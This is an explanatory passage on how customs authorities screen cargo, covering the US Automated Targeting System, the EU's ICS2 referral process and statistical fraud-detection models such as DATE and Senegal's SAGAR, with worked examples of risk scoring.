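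During a public consultation on ATS, one commenter objected that computer algorithms could not make accurate security judgements. In *Privacy Act of 1974* (2010), a rule that exempts parts of ATS from that Act, DHS replied that ATS doesn't make decisions or take enforcement action on its own, since a trained officer always examines the cargo or considers other evidence first. Automatic holds only partly fit this answer, because they stop the goods before an officer decides what happens next.

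Some targeters did not want more automation, and those at one unit feared it would make less use of what they knew about the cargo at their own port. Others valued the scores for balancing their workload. Local knowledge helps because a route that looks odd nationally may be routine in Houston, but it also makes treatment less uniform. Each unit had its own set of searches, so two ports could reach different decisions about similar shipments, and the score is the only part of the process certain to be the same at both.

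### Stopping a container before loading

The 24-hour deadline gives CBP a chance to act while the container is still in the foreign port. Under the Container Security Initiative, CBP had stationed targeters at 58 foreign ports by 2012. If a targeter considers a shipment high risk, CBP typically asks the host government to scan the container with radiation detectors and imaging equipment. If the scan is suspicious, CBP requests a physical inspection.

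If the host government refuses, CBP can issue a "do not load" order, which keeps the container off any ship bound for the United States, or let the container sail and mark it for examination on arrival. Targeters at American ports can also seek an order if neither research nor an examination abroad resolves a substantial risk. They need approval from the director of the cargo branch of CBP's National Targeting Center, which looks for threats nationwide and can consult classified databases that port staff may not have access to.

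CBP uses similar orders for air cargo, where the danger is to the aircraft. It can forbid an airline to load a package when the available information indicates an immediate or lethal threat. After incendiary devices caused fires at European air cargo facilities in July 2024, CBP decided it needed more data for these assessments. Its November 2025 rule requires the consignee's email address and telephone number for every filing. If the shipper isn't a verified known shipper, CBP may also require the age of the customer's account, how often the customer ships, and the IP address of the device used to order the shipment. These details give CBP information about a trader's behavior in addition to its declarations.

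Targeters keep reviewing the record for the container of servers while it is at sea. On arrival, an examination usually begins with an X-ray or gamma-ray image. If the image shows an anomaly, such as a dense object among the servers, officers may open the container. The minimum is stricter for cargo that travels outside containers, such as large crates. HSToday reported that officers must physically examine any such shipment that the risk assessment has put on hold.

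Officers at the six units also examined some containers regardless of risk, for example every seventh container off a ship, and CBP runs a separate programme that selects containers at random. About 99% of all containers pass through radiation detectors before they leave the port, whatever their score.

### How examination results return to the system

After the examination, the officer enters the findings in the Cargo Enforcement Reporting and Tracking System (CERTS), a part of ATS that CBP introduced in 2008. CERTS links each finding to the reason for targeting the shipment, the decisions officers made, the goods, the parties and the manifest. ATS also records which rules produced each assessment. Before CERTS, CBP had no automated way to compare the results of random examinations with the results for shipments that ATS had selected.

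Analysts can use this history to see how well individual rules perform. Suppose officers examined 400 shipments that had triggered the first-time importer rule and found violations in 2, or 0.5%. They also examined 300 with odd routing and found violations in 12, or 4%. An analyst might propose reducing the 20 points for a first-time importer and raising the 25 for odd routing. She would first have to check how many shipments had triggered both rules, because the same violation could appear in both counts.

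The findings don't change the weights automatically. For a substantial update, experts from headquarters and the ports first discuss possible changes at a conference. CBP staff then identify what the weight set needs to do, design alternative versions, test them, choose one and monitor it. CBP held a conference on the 10+2 data in February 2009, designed and evaluated five versions, and didn't put the chosen one into use until early 2011.

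CBP tightened the procedure in May 2015 by requiring programme managers to compare any proposed weight set with the existing one before deciding whether to adopt it. They must also review the weight set if it misses its performance target in two consecutive quarters, according to GAO.

### Scoring exports

A restricted AI chip that leaves the United States goes through a different part of ATS. DHS called this module ATS-Outbound in 2007 and ATS-AntiTerrorism by 2012. It sorts the export data that companies file electronically with the government, compares the data with rules and scores them. It also screens the people named in the export documents.

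The module covers several offences that matter for chips. DHS wrote in 2007 that the module helped to identify exports with a high risk of containing goods that need specific licences. The 2012 assessment adds "dual use technology", meaning goods with both civilian and military uses, alongside smuggled currency and narcotics. Officers can search the export data, write their own rule criteria, keep lists of entities to watch and enter the findings of outbound examinations. In 2017 DHS again said that exports were scored, and listed breaches of financial sanctions among the risks.

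In principle, the module could add points for each warning sign in a shipment like the transit port's "computer parts", and officers could then hold the boxes before they leave.

The public documents don't show whether it would do so in practice. The privacy assessments mainly cover what personal data ATS holds and who can see them. They don't give the export module's weights, its risk bands or the share of exports that officers examine. The duties GAO describes apply to the national security score for sea imports, so officers may not have the same obligation to hold a shipment with a high export score.

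The timing of the data also limits what an export score can detect. The declaration names the recipient and destination the exporter states at departure. If a recipient in Malaysia sends the chips on to China six months later, nobody files a new American export declaration, so the module has no new data to score.

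## How does the EU's Import Control System 2 screen goods before arrival?

The European Union (EU) collects security data about incoming goods through Import Control System 2 (ICS2), which all its member states share with Switzerland, Norway and Northern Ireland. An entry summary declaration must be filed before goods arrive, and customs authorities use it to look for dangerous or illegal cargo. If the declaration leaves them in doubt, they can send the trader a request or instruction, called a referral, normally before they finish the risk analysis. The public guidance describes risk "hits" that analysts review, whereas the American system adds up points.

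In October 2010, explosive devices turned up in a shipment on an aircraft passing through the EU on its way to the United States. According to *EU Customs pre-arrival security and safety programme*, an early official description of the new system, the incident exposed gaps in the EU's first Import Control System and prompted the review that led to its replacement, ICS2.

### Who files the declaration

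The carrier is normally responsible for filing, according to the European Commission's *ICS2 Operational guidance*. The importer, the consignee or anyone else who can present the goods to customs may file instead. The duty also covers cargo that stays on board while a ship or aircraft calls at an EU port or airport.

Carriers often know little about what they carry. An airline may sell space to a freight forwarder, a company that combines many customers' goods and arranges their transport. The airline knows the flight and the total weight, but the forwarder knows what each customer is sending and may not want to share its customer list with the airline. ICS2 therefore allows multiple filing, in which each party sends customs the part it knows. A complete sea cargo declaration has three main layers of data about the goods.

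- The master level describes the carrier's own transport contract, including the total weight and number of packages.
- The house level describes each customer's consignment, with its sender, recipient and individual goods.
- The goods shipment level names the buyer and seller, whose details come from commercial papers such as invoices. Air declarations omit this level.

ICS2 links these filings by matching the number of the master transport document and the identification numbers of the carrier and the other filers. Each filer names the party that still has to file data. For example, a shipping line names a forwarder, and the forwarder names a consignee who has agreed to report the buyer and seller. If the consignee doesn't file, ICS2 alerts the forwarder and reminds the consignee. It doesn't notify the shipping line, which doesn't know about their arrangement.

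Multiple filing lets customs get information more directly from the people who know the goods, and makes each of them legally responsible for the accuracy of their own part. But if a forwarder enters the wrong document number, ICS2 can't link its filing and the declaration stays incomplete. At first, this honest mistake may look the same as a deliberately withheld filing.

### What traders send, and by when

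Air cargo needs two sets of data because a bomb could destroy the aircraft before it reaches the EU. The minimum set, known as "7+1", is due before loading. According to the *ICS2 Operational guidance for air cargo general* (2024) from DG TAXUD, the Commission's department for taxation and customs, this set consists of the sender's name and address, the recipient's name and address, the number of packages, the gross weight and a description of the goods, plus the number of the transport document. The full declaration adds details such as the flight, its route and times, and the tariff codes of the goods.

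| Transport | Latest time to file |
|---|---|
| Air, minimum data | Before loading |
| Air, full declaration, flight under 4 hours | Take-off |
| Air, full declaration, longer flight | 4 hours before arrival at the first EU airport |
| Sea, containers on long routes | 24 hours before loading |
| Sea, bulk or loose cargo on long routes | 4 hours before arrival |
| Sea, short routes, such as from Britain or Morocco | 2 hours before arrival |
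| Inland waterway | 2 hours before arrival |
| Rail | 2 hours before arrival, or 1 hour for journeys under 2 hours |
| Road | 1 hour before arrival |

These deadlines determine what customs can do about a risk. For containers on long sea routes, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/2447* (2015) gives customs 24 hours after receiving the declaration to complete the analysis, unless customs identifies a risk or needs to look further. If the carrier files on time, customs should normally have finished before the ship is loaded. A lorry declared an hour before it reaches the border is already on the road, so customs can't stop the goods from setting out, but it can question the driver's company or inspect the goods.

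### Stop words and rejected filings

ICS2 first checks a filing's format and content and looks for duplicates. If the filing fails, the trader receives an error message and must correct the data and file again. A rejected filing gets no registration number and goes no further, so customs analysts don't spend time on it.

Stop words are terms too vague to describe goods. The European Commission publishes a list of them so that ICS2 can reject such descriptions before any risk analysis, and it scheduled an updated list to take effect on 3 August 2026. Airlines have passed similar rules on to customers. IAG Cargo warns that "courier" is not an acceptable description under EU guidance, and SAS Cargo's *ICS2 Compliance Requirements for EU and Northern Ireland Shipments* says the airline will refuse vague descriptions from April 2025.

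Customs authorities keep most of their targeting criteria secret, but publishing the list of stop words makes sense because traders who know them will write better descriptions, which is what customs wants. However, a smuggler can replace "parts" with "parts for washing machines", and the description will pass because it is specific, even if it is false.

For traders, rejections may be far more common than referrals. At a workshop held by the airline association IATA, Air France-KLM reported that it had received many error messages from ICS2 but no referrals. This is one airline group's early experience, and it doesn't show how often analysts question filings from forwarders or postal operators.

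Online shopping poses a particular problem because one consignment can contain thousands of parcels. The Commission requires a separate house-level entry for each parcel and each item inside it, so a seller can't cover the whole consignment with one generic description.

### How national authorities share the analysis

ICS2's central database, called the common repository, stores each declaration until the goods arrive and supports the risk analysis. National customs authorities make the decisions. Responsibility generally lies with the country where the trader must file, usually the first one the goods will enter. If automated analysis produces a hit, that country's analysts assess it manually. Other countries involved in the movement can make recommendations, but the responsible country sends the referrals and closes the case.

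A container might enter the EU in Greece, stay on the ship and be unloaded in Italy. If Greek customs finds a threat that needs action on arrival, it must act at the Greek port. If the risk is less urgent, Greek customs must send its results to every customs office that the journey may concern and, where necessary, advise on the best place to inspect. Italian officers could then open the container when it is unloaded, so the Greek port would not have to take it off the ship.

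The common risk criteria are the shared part of the targeting rules. The European Commission's *Customs risk management* explains that the Commission and member states agree on them and that customs authorities throughout the EU use them to select shipments that threaten safety, security or public revenue. Goods can move freely within the EU once customs has released them, so without a shared minimum a smuggler could choose the port with the weakest rules. Member states also use a separate system, CRMS2, to warn one another about new risks.

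The published documents give the deadlines, the message formats and the codes for individual questions, but not the common risk criteria or the values that produce a hit. The referral guidance also leaves out how customs authorities analyse risks together. The notice telling traders that an assessment is complete doesn't include what customs concluded. Outsiders therefore can't test the indicators, just as they can't test those in the restricted volume of the WCO's Compendium.

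The Commission credits ICS2 with several successes in 2025, including seizures of more than 2 tonnes of cocaine in Valencia and, through Dutch and German cooperation, almost 7.9 million untaxed cigarettes disguised as disposable bowls. In Denmark, a missing declaration led officers to a suspected scheme to evade alcohol duty. The Commission chose these cases as success stories and doesn't report how many inspections found nothing, so readers can't calculate a hit rate from them.

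### The graded responses

Air cargo goes through two risk analyses. The one before loading covers only bombs and incendiary devices that could bring down the aircraft. If it reveals another concern, such as drugs, customs lets the goods fly and carries the concern over to the analysis before arrival, which covers a much wider range of threats, including weapons, narcotics, unsafe products and dual-use goods. Suspicion that a box holds controlled AI chips would therefore not be enough to keep it off the plane.

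DG TAXUD's guidance on air cargo referrals, *Orientações da UE relativas aos protocolos de consulta sobre a carga aérea* (2020), specifies a response to each finding made before loading.

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| Mandatory data are missing | Reject the filing |
| The data are too thin to judge the risk | Request for information |
| There may be a security risk | Request for screening |
| There is a confirmed security risk | "Do not load" |
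| The analysis ends without a threat | Assessment complete |

Customs doesn't have to work through the responses in order. If it already has strong evidence of a bomb, it can issue a "do not load" instruction without asking any questions. But the response must be proportionate to the risk.

#### Request for information

An analyst sends this request manually when automated analysis has found a hit and the declaration doesn't contain enough information to resolve it. The request goes to whoever filed the data in question, such as a forwarder for a customer's goods or an airline for its own transport document.

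Before the goods arrive, the analyst can ask for information or a corrected filing. DG TAXUD's *ICS2 Pre-arrival referral guidance* (2024) lists dozens of standard codes for these requests, such as F605 for a more detailed description of the goods. In one example, customs can't find a recipient called "Qwerty 55" in the company register and asks for the real name. The codes avoid the need for translation and make the answers easier to sort. Some traders let customs look up missing facts in the company's computer system, which can make a referral unnecessary.

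The goods can usually keep moving in the meantime, although air cargo should go no further than the last airport before the EU until the filer has replied. The filer must reply, and the analyst may then accept the answer, ask again or choose a stronger response. If the trader corrects the declaration, the automated analysis runs again on the new data, because a new address or description may produce a different hit.

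Traders can no longer amend a declaration once customs has told them it will examine the goods or has established that the details are wrong. Without that limit, a smuggler could file a false description and correct it only after learning of a planned examination.

#### Request for screening

Here "screening" means a physical security check, and the request applies only to air cargo. Customs needs reasonable grounds to suspect a serious threat to aviation before it can require the filer to have the consignment checked to the EU's standard for high-risk cargo and mail, which is stricter than the routine check. If someone has already checked the goods to that standard, the filer can report that instead.

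The airline or an approved security agent therefore does the work in the country of departure, where EU customs officers have no general power to open boxes. Customs doesn't have to send anyone, but it must rely on the check and the report, and it can finish the analysis only after the filer has sent the results.

#### "Do not load"

This instruction records a decision customs has already made, although the guidance groups it with the referrals. It goes to both the filer and the carrier, and the carrier must keep the goods off the aircraft or ship. For a sea container, the responsible country also calls and emails both parties to explain the threat.

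Customs can issue the instruction only for air cargo before loading and for containers on long sea routes. For the containers, it must do so within 24 hours of receiving the declaration. If an analyst tries to issue it later, ICS2 changes it to a recommendation to inspect the container on arrival. Customs never issues the instruction for lorries or trains because it gets their data too late for the instruction to be useful.

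#### Assessment complete

This notice requires no action from the trader. DG TAXUD expects ICS2 to send it automatically in the large majority of cases, without an analyst seeing the declaration. Before loading, ICS2 sends a separate notice for each consignment. After the pre-arrival analysis, it sends one notice for the whole declaration, excluding any container that customs has stopped.

The notice does not certify that the goods are safe, and customs can still inspect them when they land. If new intelligence arrives after the notice, customs can also send a request or a "do not load" instruction, and the trader must comply.

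An airline that loads cargo before receiving the notice does so at its own risk. Many airlines will prefer to wait, and SAS Cargo moves goods to a later flight if the questions are still unanswered at its deadline. A slow answer to a simple question can therefore delay a shipment by a day or more, even if customs never suspected anything serious.

### One consignment with a vague description

In a hypothetical example, a forwarder in Kuala Lumpur is sending a customer's box of 20 graphics cards to a company in Frankfurt on a 12-hour direct flight. The sequence follows the guidance.

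1. The forwarder files the minimum data and describes the goods as "parts". If that word is on the stop-word list, ICS2 rejects the filing and sends an error message.
2. The forwarder files again with "computer parts". ICS2 accepts the filing, issues a registration number and starts the analysis for explosives.
3. The new description produces a hit because the box is unusually heavy for its contents. A German analyst can't tell what is inside and sends the forwarder a request for information. The box goes on to the airport while the forwarder looks for the invoice.
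4. The forwarder replies that the box contains "20 graphics cards for servers, in steel housings" and attaches the invoice. This explains the weight, so the analyst closes the case and ICS2 sends an "assessment complete" notice. The airline loads the box.
5. The full declaration is due 4 hours before landing, which may be as late as 8 hours after take-off. The airline files the flight details and the forwarder files the details of the box, and ICS2 links them.
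6. The analysis before arrival now covers all other security risks. An analyst wonders whether the cards are dual-use goods and asks the forwarder for the exact model numbers.
7. If the answer is satisfactory, ICS2 sends another "assessment complete" notice. If the forwarder's answer is evasive, customs can inspect the box in Frankfurt or impose a penalty.

If the invoice at step 4 had listed goods that weighed far less than the box, the analyst could have requested screening, and the forwarder would have had to get the box checked in Kuala Lumpur. The box could then have flown if the check found no threat. If the check had found an explosive device, customs would have issued a "do not load" instruction and the airline would have followed its emergency security procedures.

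By step 6 the box is in the air, so the strongest measure left is to inspect it on landing. That is acceptable for graphics cards, because they don't endanger the plane and customs can still seize them in Frankfurt.

### From March 2021 to the customs reform

The EU introduced ICS2 in three releases. The first, on 15 March 2021, covered express and postal consignments by air and required only the minimum data before loading. The Commission set 1 March 2023 as the start of the second, which covered all air cargo and required full declarations by air. AviationPros' *What Cargo Handlers Need to Know about ICS2* gives the same date, but Lufthansa Cargo's *ICS2 EU Customs Data Requirements* (2024) gives 1 July 2023. The dates may differ because the Commission let air carriers connect gradually.

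Sea, road and rail were originally due to follow on 1 March 2024, but this was delayed, and road and rail didn't join until 2025. According to the Commission's current page, every consignment entering the EU by any means of transport should have had a valid declaration since 1 June 2026. For road and rail, the only remaining choice is how the data reach ICS2. In countries that have opted in, a haulier can include the security data in its transit declaration, and the transit system passes them to ICS2.

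Some carriers now enforce the filing duty themselves. Maersk (2026) announced that from 30 September 2026 it would not confirm cargo for loading until the EU system had issued a registration number. The number shows that ICS2 has accepted a filing, but not that customs has finished its analysis. Maersk's rule will catch missing declarations, but dangerous cargo with a well-written declaration can still get a number.

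A wider reform would move more of the analysis to the EU level. In May 2023 the Commission proposed an EU Customs Data Hub, where traders would submit their data once instead of dealing with many national systems. A new EU Customs Authority would manage the hub and analyse risks across the EU, while national officers would still carry out the inspections. Under the proposal, the hub would handle online shopping parcels from 2028. Other traders could join from 2032 and would have to by 2038.

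## How do customs authorities combine rules with statistical models?

Analysts write customs rules by hand, while a statistical model uses the results of past examinations to estimate how likely a shipment is to involve a violation. According to the WTO's *Big data, data analytics, artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2022), around half of customs authorities used some combination of big data analytics, AI and machine learning, and the other half planned to. An authority that adopts a model can keep its rules, because adding up their points is already a rough way of estimating a probability.

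### From points to probability

Suppose 1% of shipments involve a violation, so the odds of a violation are 1 to 99. Suppose also that first-time importers account for 40% of the violations but only 10% of the harmless shipments. This indicator's likelihood ratio is then 40 divided by 10, or 4. If vague descriptions appear on 36% of the shipments with violations and 12% of the harmless ones, their likelihood ratio is 3.

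Under Bayes' rule, an indicator multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio. If the two indicators are independent, both among violations and among harmless shipments, then a shipment with both has these odds:

odds = (1 / 99) × 4 × 3 = 12 / 99

That means 12 violations for every 99 harmless shipments, or a probability of 12 / 111, about 10.8%.

A points system adds numbers, while this calculation multiplies them. Logarithms connect the two, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms:

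log(new odds) = log(old odds) + log(4) + log(3)

If each weight is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, the total score measures how far the indicators move the odds. If 10 points stood for a doubling of the odds, a first-time importer would get 20 points and a vague description about 16. An indicator more common among harmless shipments than among violations would get negative points. On this scale, subtracting 40 points for membership of a security programme, as in the Port Klang servers example, would make sense only if membership were 16 times as common among harmless shipments as among violations.

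The final risk still depends on the starting risk. The same 36 points that raise a 1% risk to 10.8% would raise a 0.01% risk to only about 0.12%.

The assumption of independence often fails, as with the new importer who left out an address. Suppose 84% of new importers write vague descriptions, against 4% of established importers, whether or not they are smuggling. These figures still produce the overall rates of 36% and 12%. But once an officer knows the importer is new, the vague description adds no evidence of smuggling. The table shows what would happen among 100,000 shipments.

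| Shipments | Violations | Harmless | Probability of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-time importer | 400 | 9,900 | 3.9% |
| Both indicators, if independent | 144 | 1,188 | 10.8% |
| Both indicators, if vagueness only reflects inexperience | 336 | 8,316 | 3.9% |

Adding both weights would overstate the risk almost threefold. CBP keeps its weights secret, so outsiders can't tell how closely they match likelihood ratios or how much they correct for such overlaps.

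### What a model adds and what rules keep

A trained model can correct for the overlap because it estimates all the weights together. Logistic regression, one of the simplest methods, adjusts the weights until the predicted probabilities fit the known results of past declarations as well as possible. In the example above, it would keep the weight for a first-time importer and reduce the weight for a vague description to almost zero.

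Other models can learn interactions, where two features matter more together than their separate weights suggest. A decision tree sorts declarations through a series of questions, such as whether the goods weigh more than 100 kg and then whether there are more than five items. Each path through the tree combines several conditions, much like an analyst's rule, but an algorithm selects the conditions from the data. Gradient boosting builds many small trees in sequence, each correcting some of the errors left by the earlier ones.

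A model can also rank shipments within a risk band. Suppose 300 shipments fall in the high-risk band, 12 of them are violations, and the port can examine only 100. Officers who chose 100 at random would find about 4 violations. If a model ranked 9 of the 12 in its top 100, officers would find those 9 with the same number of examinations.

Rules are still better suited to legal prohibitions. If goods need a licence, officers have to check for one however low the estimated risk is. Tactical rules also remain useful for fresh intelligence, because a model trained on last year's cases would not reflect an informant's tip about a warehouse from yesterday.

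Another advantage of rules is that an officer can explain them. *DATE* (Kim, Tsai and colleagues, 2020), a paper on a model for detecting customs fraud, points out that an inspection may involve reading dozens of documents, searching hundreds of packages and calming an angry trader. Inspectors may resist a model that gives them no reason to do all this.

Rules can be crude, though. Laporte's *Risk management systems* describes systems in which a listed country of origin triggers an inspection even if the importer is well known and reliable. Such a rule doesn't grade shipments by how suspicious they are, so inspectors carry out many inspections and find few violations.

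### Three ways to combine them

#### Rules first, with a model for the rest

Senegal designed its SAGAR system to combine rules with statistical scores. Geourjon, Laporte and colleagues (2012) explain in *Inspecting less to inspect better* that the system sends every declaration from an unregistered importer for detailed inspection. It also selects registered importers not inspected in the past three months. It scores the other registered importers' declarations on past fraud rates for the importer, product, country of origin and customs regime (the legal procedure under which the goods enter). It also selects some declarations for inspection at random.

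Under this arrangement, mandatory checks go ahead even when the score is low. But unregistered importers account for about 40% of Senegal's import transactions, so inspections required by the rules may take up most of the inspectors' time before they reach any selected by the model. Geourjon and colleagues warn that too many criteria for automatic inspection would cancel out the benefit of scoring.

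#### Model output as an input to the rules

Mali's analysts used past fraud rates to label importers, products and countries of origin as low, medium or high risk. Simple rules then combined the labels, for instance by sending a declaration for inspection if two of the three were high. Mali used this method partly because its customs software didn't allow outside additions. An officer can easily explain a decision made this way, but the labels discard information, since an importer with a 50% fraud rate may get the same label as one with 5%.

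In a points system, the model's prediction could trigger a rule worth, say, 25 points. The designer would have to avoid counting the same evidence twice. If the model already predicts higher risk for first-time importers, a separate rule for them should add few points or none.

#### Separate quotas

A hypothetical port that examines 100 shipments a day might select 50 by rules, 40 with a model and 10 at random. Officers would then never have to weigh an informant's tip against a probability from the model. Managers could also compare the methods, provided they looked at the last shipments each one selected as well as its average hit rate.

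Suppose that in a month the 300 lowest-ranked shipments selected by rules yield 3 violations, while the 300 lowest-ranked selected by the model yield 15. Moving ten examinations a day from the rules to the model would probably find more violations, but slightly fewer than 12 more a month, because the added shipments would rank lower on the model's list than those already examined. The rules' average hit rate could hide this if their first few selections were excellent. Managers would still have to keep any checks required by law, even those that rarely found violations, and decide which method's quota a shipment counts toward when both select it.

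### Statistical scoring in Senegal

Laporte tested six scoring methods on 104,697 declarations that two customs offices in Dakar received over twelve months. Officers recorded violations in 1,105 of them, or 1.06%. Laporte calculated the share of declarations with a violation for each importer, freight agent, product, origin, place of dispatch and customs regime.

The simpler methods combined the shares for three of these criteria. For example, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, an importer share of 4%, a product share of 2% and an origin share of 1% would give a score of 2.8%. The more elaborate methods estimated the weights by regression. Logit and probit models are regressions that keep the predicted probability between 0 and 1.

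The table compares the methods at the available cut-offs closest to examining a tenth of all declarations.

| Method | Declarations examined | Share of violations found |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 9.9% | 89.0% |
| Weighted average | 9.2% | 90.0% |
| Highest of the three rates | 11.2% | 84.8% |
| Linear regression | 11.0% | 92.0% |
| Logit | 11.9% | 82.6% |
| Probit | 10.3% | 84.4% |

A weighted average that an officer could calculate by hand did better than the logit and probit models, which are better suited in theory to yes-or-no outcomes. Laporte thinks the most likely reason is the quality of the data, which recorded so few violations, and expects these models to regain their advantage as records improve. The difference disappeared at lower inspection rates. When about 2% of declarations were inspected, the weighted average and the probit model each found about 51% of violations.

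The high percentages are probably too optimistic, because Laporte describes no separate test period. If he tested the methods on the same year he used to calculate the rates, an importer who had filed once and been caught would have a violation rate of 100%, and the score would appear to predict the violation that had produced it.

Geourjon and colleagues avoided this problem when they tested the scoring part of SAGAR. They calibrated it on four quarters of data and applied it to the following quarter, using only registered importers. In the first quarter of 2011, the existing systems sent about 5,200 declarations for strict inspection, and officers found 34 violations. SAGAR would have selected about 2,000 declarations, containing 28 of the 34 violations. In the second quarter, it would have selected fewer than 1,400 declarations, compared with more than 4,800 under the existing systems,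 but these would have contained only 24 of 45 violations.

Random selections of the same size from the old systems' inspections would have contained about 13 violations in each quarter. The score was therefore useful, but the share of known violations it found fell from 82% to 53%. With so few cases, part of this drop could be due to chance. Geourjon and colleagues expected the other parts of SAGAR to catch virtually all the remaining cases, but the test did not check whether they would.

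### DATE and the BACUDA project

The WCO launched BACUDA (Band of Customs Data Analysts) in September 2019 to help customs administrations use data analysis. With Korean funding, the project brings customs experts together with university researchers, trains officers and releases free software. Its best-known product is DATE, a four-step model that looks mainly for importers who understate the value of their goods to avoid tax.

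1. One hundred small decision trees sort the declaration. Each tree assigns it to a group defined by a few conditions, such as a low ratio of tax to value and a price above $2 per kg.
2. The model converts each group into a list of numbers that it has learned from past declarations.
3. A method called attention gives more weight to some groups than others, depending on the importer and the tariff code.
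4. The model predicts both the probability of fraud and the extra tax that an inspection would bring in.

WCO (2020) compares this to the head of a targeting centre who receives reports from 100 analysts and gives more attention to the specialists in a particular product or importer.

Kim and colleagues used 1.93 million Nigerian import declarations from 2013 to 2017. Nigerian customs inspected nearly all imports, so the researchers had an inspection result for almost every declaration. They trained the model on earlier years and tested it on 276,440 declarations from 2017, of which 2.24% were fraudulent. The table shows what each method would have found if officers had examined only the 1% of declarations it ranked highest.

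| Ranking method | Hit rate | True positive rate | Share of extra revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest declared value | 2.8% | 1.2% | 15.2% |
| Importer's past fraud rate | 11.4% | 5.1% | 4.4% |
| Anomaly detection | 5.6% | 2.5% | 14.3% |
| Boosted decision trees | 90.0% | 40.2% | 24.6% |
| DATE, by probability of fraud | 92.7% | 41.3% | 45.0% |
| DATE, by predicted revenue | 82.3% | 36.6% | 49.3% |

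Even with a perfect ranking, inspecting the top 1% could have found only about 45% of the frauds, because there were more than twice as many frauds as inspections. DATE's lift was about 41. But ordinary boosted trees had almost the same hit rate, so DATE's main advantage was finding the frauds that cost the most tax. The paper's abstract reports the 92.7% hit rate and the 49.3% share of revenue together, although they come from different rankings. An authority would have to choose one ranking or accept a compromise between them.

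DATE also worked on importers absent from the training data. When officers examined the top 5% of this group's declarations, about 46% were fraudulent, and these made up about 90% of the group's frauds. This matters because a smuggler can register a new company to escape a bad record. However, the frauds in the data involved false declarations, so the test doesn't show whether DATE would find goods that nobody had declared.

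A fault in the data makes the main results less certain. For fraudulent imports, the data contained the values that customs recorded after correcting the declaration, instead of the importer's original values. The model may therefore have learned to recognise traces of the correction, which wouldn't exist before an inspection. To check, Kim and colleagues reduced the values of the fraudulent imports by about 40%. The hit rate in the top 1% stayed above 92%, while the share of revenue found in the top 5% fell from 84% to about 77%. This is reassuring, but a roughly uniform cut can't reproduce all the ways real importers misstate values.

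Few countries have Nigeria's nearly complete records. *Knowledge Sharing via Domain Adaptation in Customs Fraud Detection* (Park, Kim and Cha, 2022) tests a way for countries to share learned fraud patterns while keeping their trade data private. Using more than 8 million declarations, it reports that participating countries could improve their detection by up to 2 to 11 times. In June 2022 the WCO released LITE DATE, a simpler version of the DATE model, with its source code and a training course (WCO, *An analytic model for fraud detection and advanced online course*, 2022).

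### Anomaly detection when there are few known violations

DATE and the Senegalese scores are trained on confirmed violations. Anomaly detection looks for records that differ from the rest, so a customs service can use it before it has confirmed any violations. One common method, Isolation Forest, repeatedly divides the data at random points. It takes far fewer divisions to separate an unusual record from the others than a typical one.

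The Nigerian results show how much worse models perform without examples of fraud. Isolation Forest, which did not use them, had a hit rate of 5.6%, about two and a half times the random rate, while boosted trees trained on them reached 90%. Unusual shipments are often lawful, since a hospital might import one scanner in ten years, and a careful smuggler will try to make a shipment look ordinary.

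*Pattern Recognition of Ozone-Depleting Substance Exports in Global Trade Data* (Bin Ramli, 2025) combines anomaly detection with rules to analyse 100,000 trade records of chemicals controlled by the Montreal Protocol. It first groups shipments by value and weight, then looks for exceptionally large trades and unusual prices per kilogram, and adds flags for tactics such as vague descriptions. It combines these results into a priority score, which it used to select 1,288 shipments for customs to review.

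The method also detected a surge of very large trades in early 2021, which Bin Ramli links to new American legislation. This suggests the method can detect real changes in trade, but companies may lawfully buy more before a restriction takes effect. The 1,288 shipments are candidates for review, and only inspections could show how many were violations.

### From past data to working ports

Tests on past data can't show how officers or smugglers will respond to a score. Officers may ignore it or search a high-scoring shipment more thoroughly, and smugglers may change their declarations once they notice which ones lead to inspections.

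Kim and colleagues planned a three-phase field test of DATE at Tin Can and Onne, two Nigerian ports that handle about 41% of the country's trade flows. Researchers would first compare the model's predictions with inspection results without showing the predictions to officers. In the second phase, officers would see the predictions before inspecting, to test whether this helped them. Customs would reduce the number of inspections only in the third phase, and would measure the savings against any lost revenue. The pilot began in March 2020, but the WCO's announcement two months later gave no results from it, so DATE's published figures show how it performed on past records, not in a port.

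A randomised trial in Pakistan could provide stronger evidence. According to the registration for *Risk Management Software and Customs Enforcement in Pakistan*, the country's tax authority planned to run the trial from 25 January to 31 March 2026, comparing its existing risk software with a new version. Both versions sort declarations into red, yellow and green channels. The trial is meant to test whether the new software identifies high-risk imports more accurately and improves officers' decisions. The registration does not include results.

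Resistance within customs authorities can also keep a promising model out of use. Geourjon and Laporte (2012) report in *Risk Management in Customs* that some West African officers refused to change their methods and that authorities feared losing revenue if they inspected less. A three-phase test like Nigeria's partly addresses that fear, because customs continues its usual inspections until it has compared the model with them.

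### What CBP says it uses

The AI inventory that DHS released in late January 2026 listed 238 uses, including 83 at CBP, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). CBP classified 49 of its entries as law enforcement. The department's law enforcement entries include "Passport Anomaly Model" and "Anomaly Detections", but neither name shows that the tool scores cargo. The listed systems are also at different stages of deployment, so an entry doesn't prove that officers rely on the system every day.

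Sabatino (2026) testified to Congress for CBP in January that, for cargo, the agency uses ATS to help identify high-risk shipments, and officers at remote command centres review vehicle scans for anomalies. The testimony does not show whether the risk score includes a trained model.

Budget and procurement documents suggest that CBP wants to use more AI. GovWin's *DHS Artificial Intelligence Efforts Sustain Momentum and Funding* reports a $732,000 increase in the 2026 budget for AI to improve models that target narcotics smuggling. It also lists $1 million for AI to process cargo trucks faster. CDO Magazine reports that CBP has asked companies for ideas on using AI to find contraband in scans, check manifests and score risks. These plans and budget figures don't show how well any deployed system works.

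The inventory may also be incomplete. Nextgov notes that the department's inspector general criticised it in February 2025 for initially omitting 66 uses from its mandatory reporting. New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* found that only 16% of the contractor-built tools in an earlier edition of the inventory came with performance information. The public record shows that CBP uses AI widely, but not whether it combines a model with its cargo rules or, if it does, which of the three designs it uses.

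### Opaque scores

Critics object that a complex model can delay a shipment for reasons no one can check. An importer who is given only a score of 0.98 can hardly respond, because the score doesn't show what to correct, such as a missing address. An officer who doesn't know where the score came from may also miss that it is based on a typing error.

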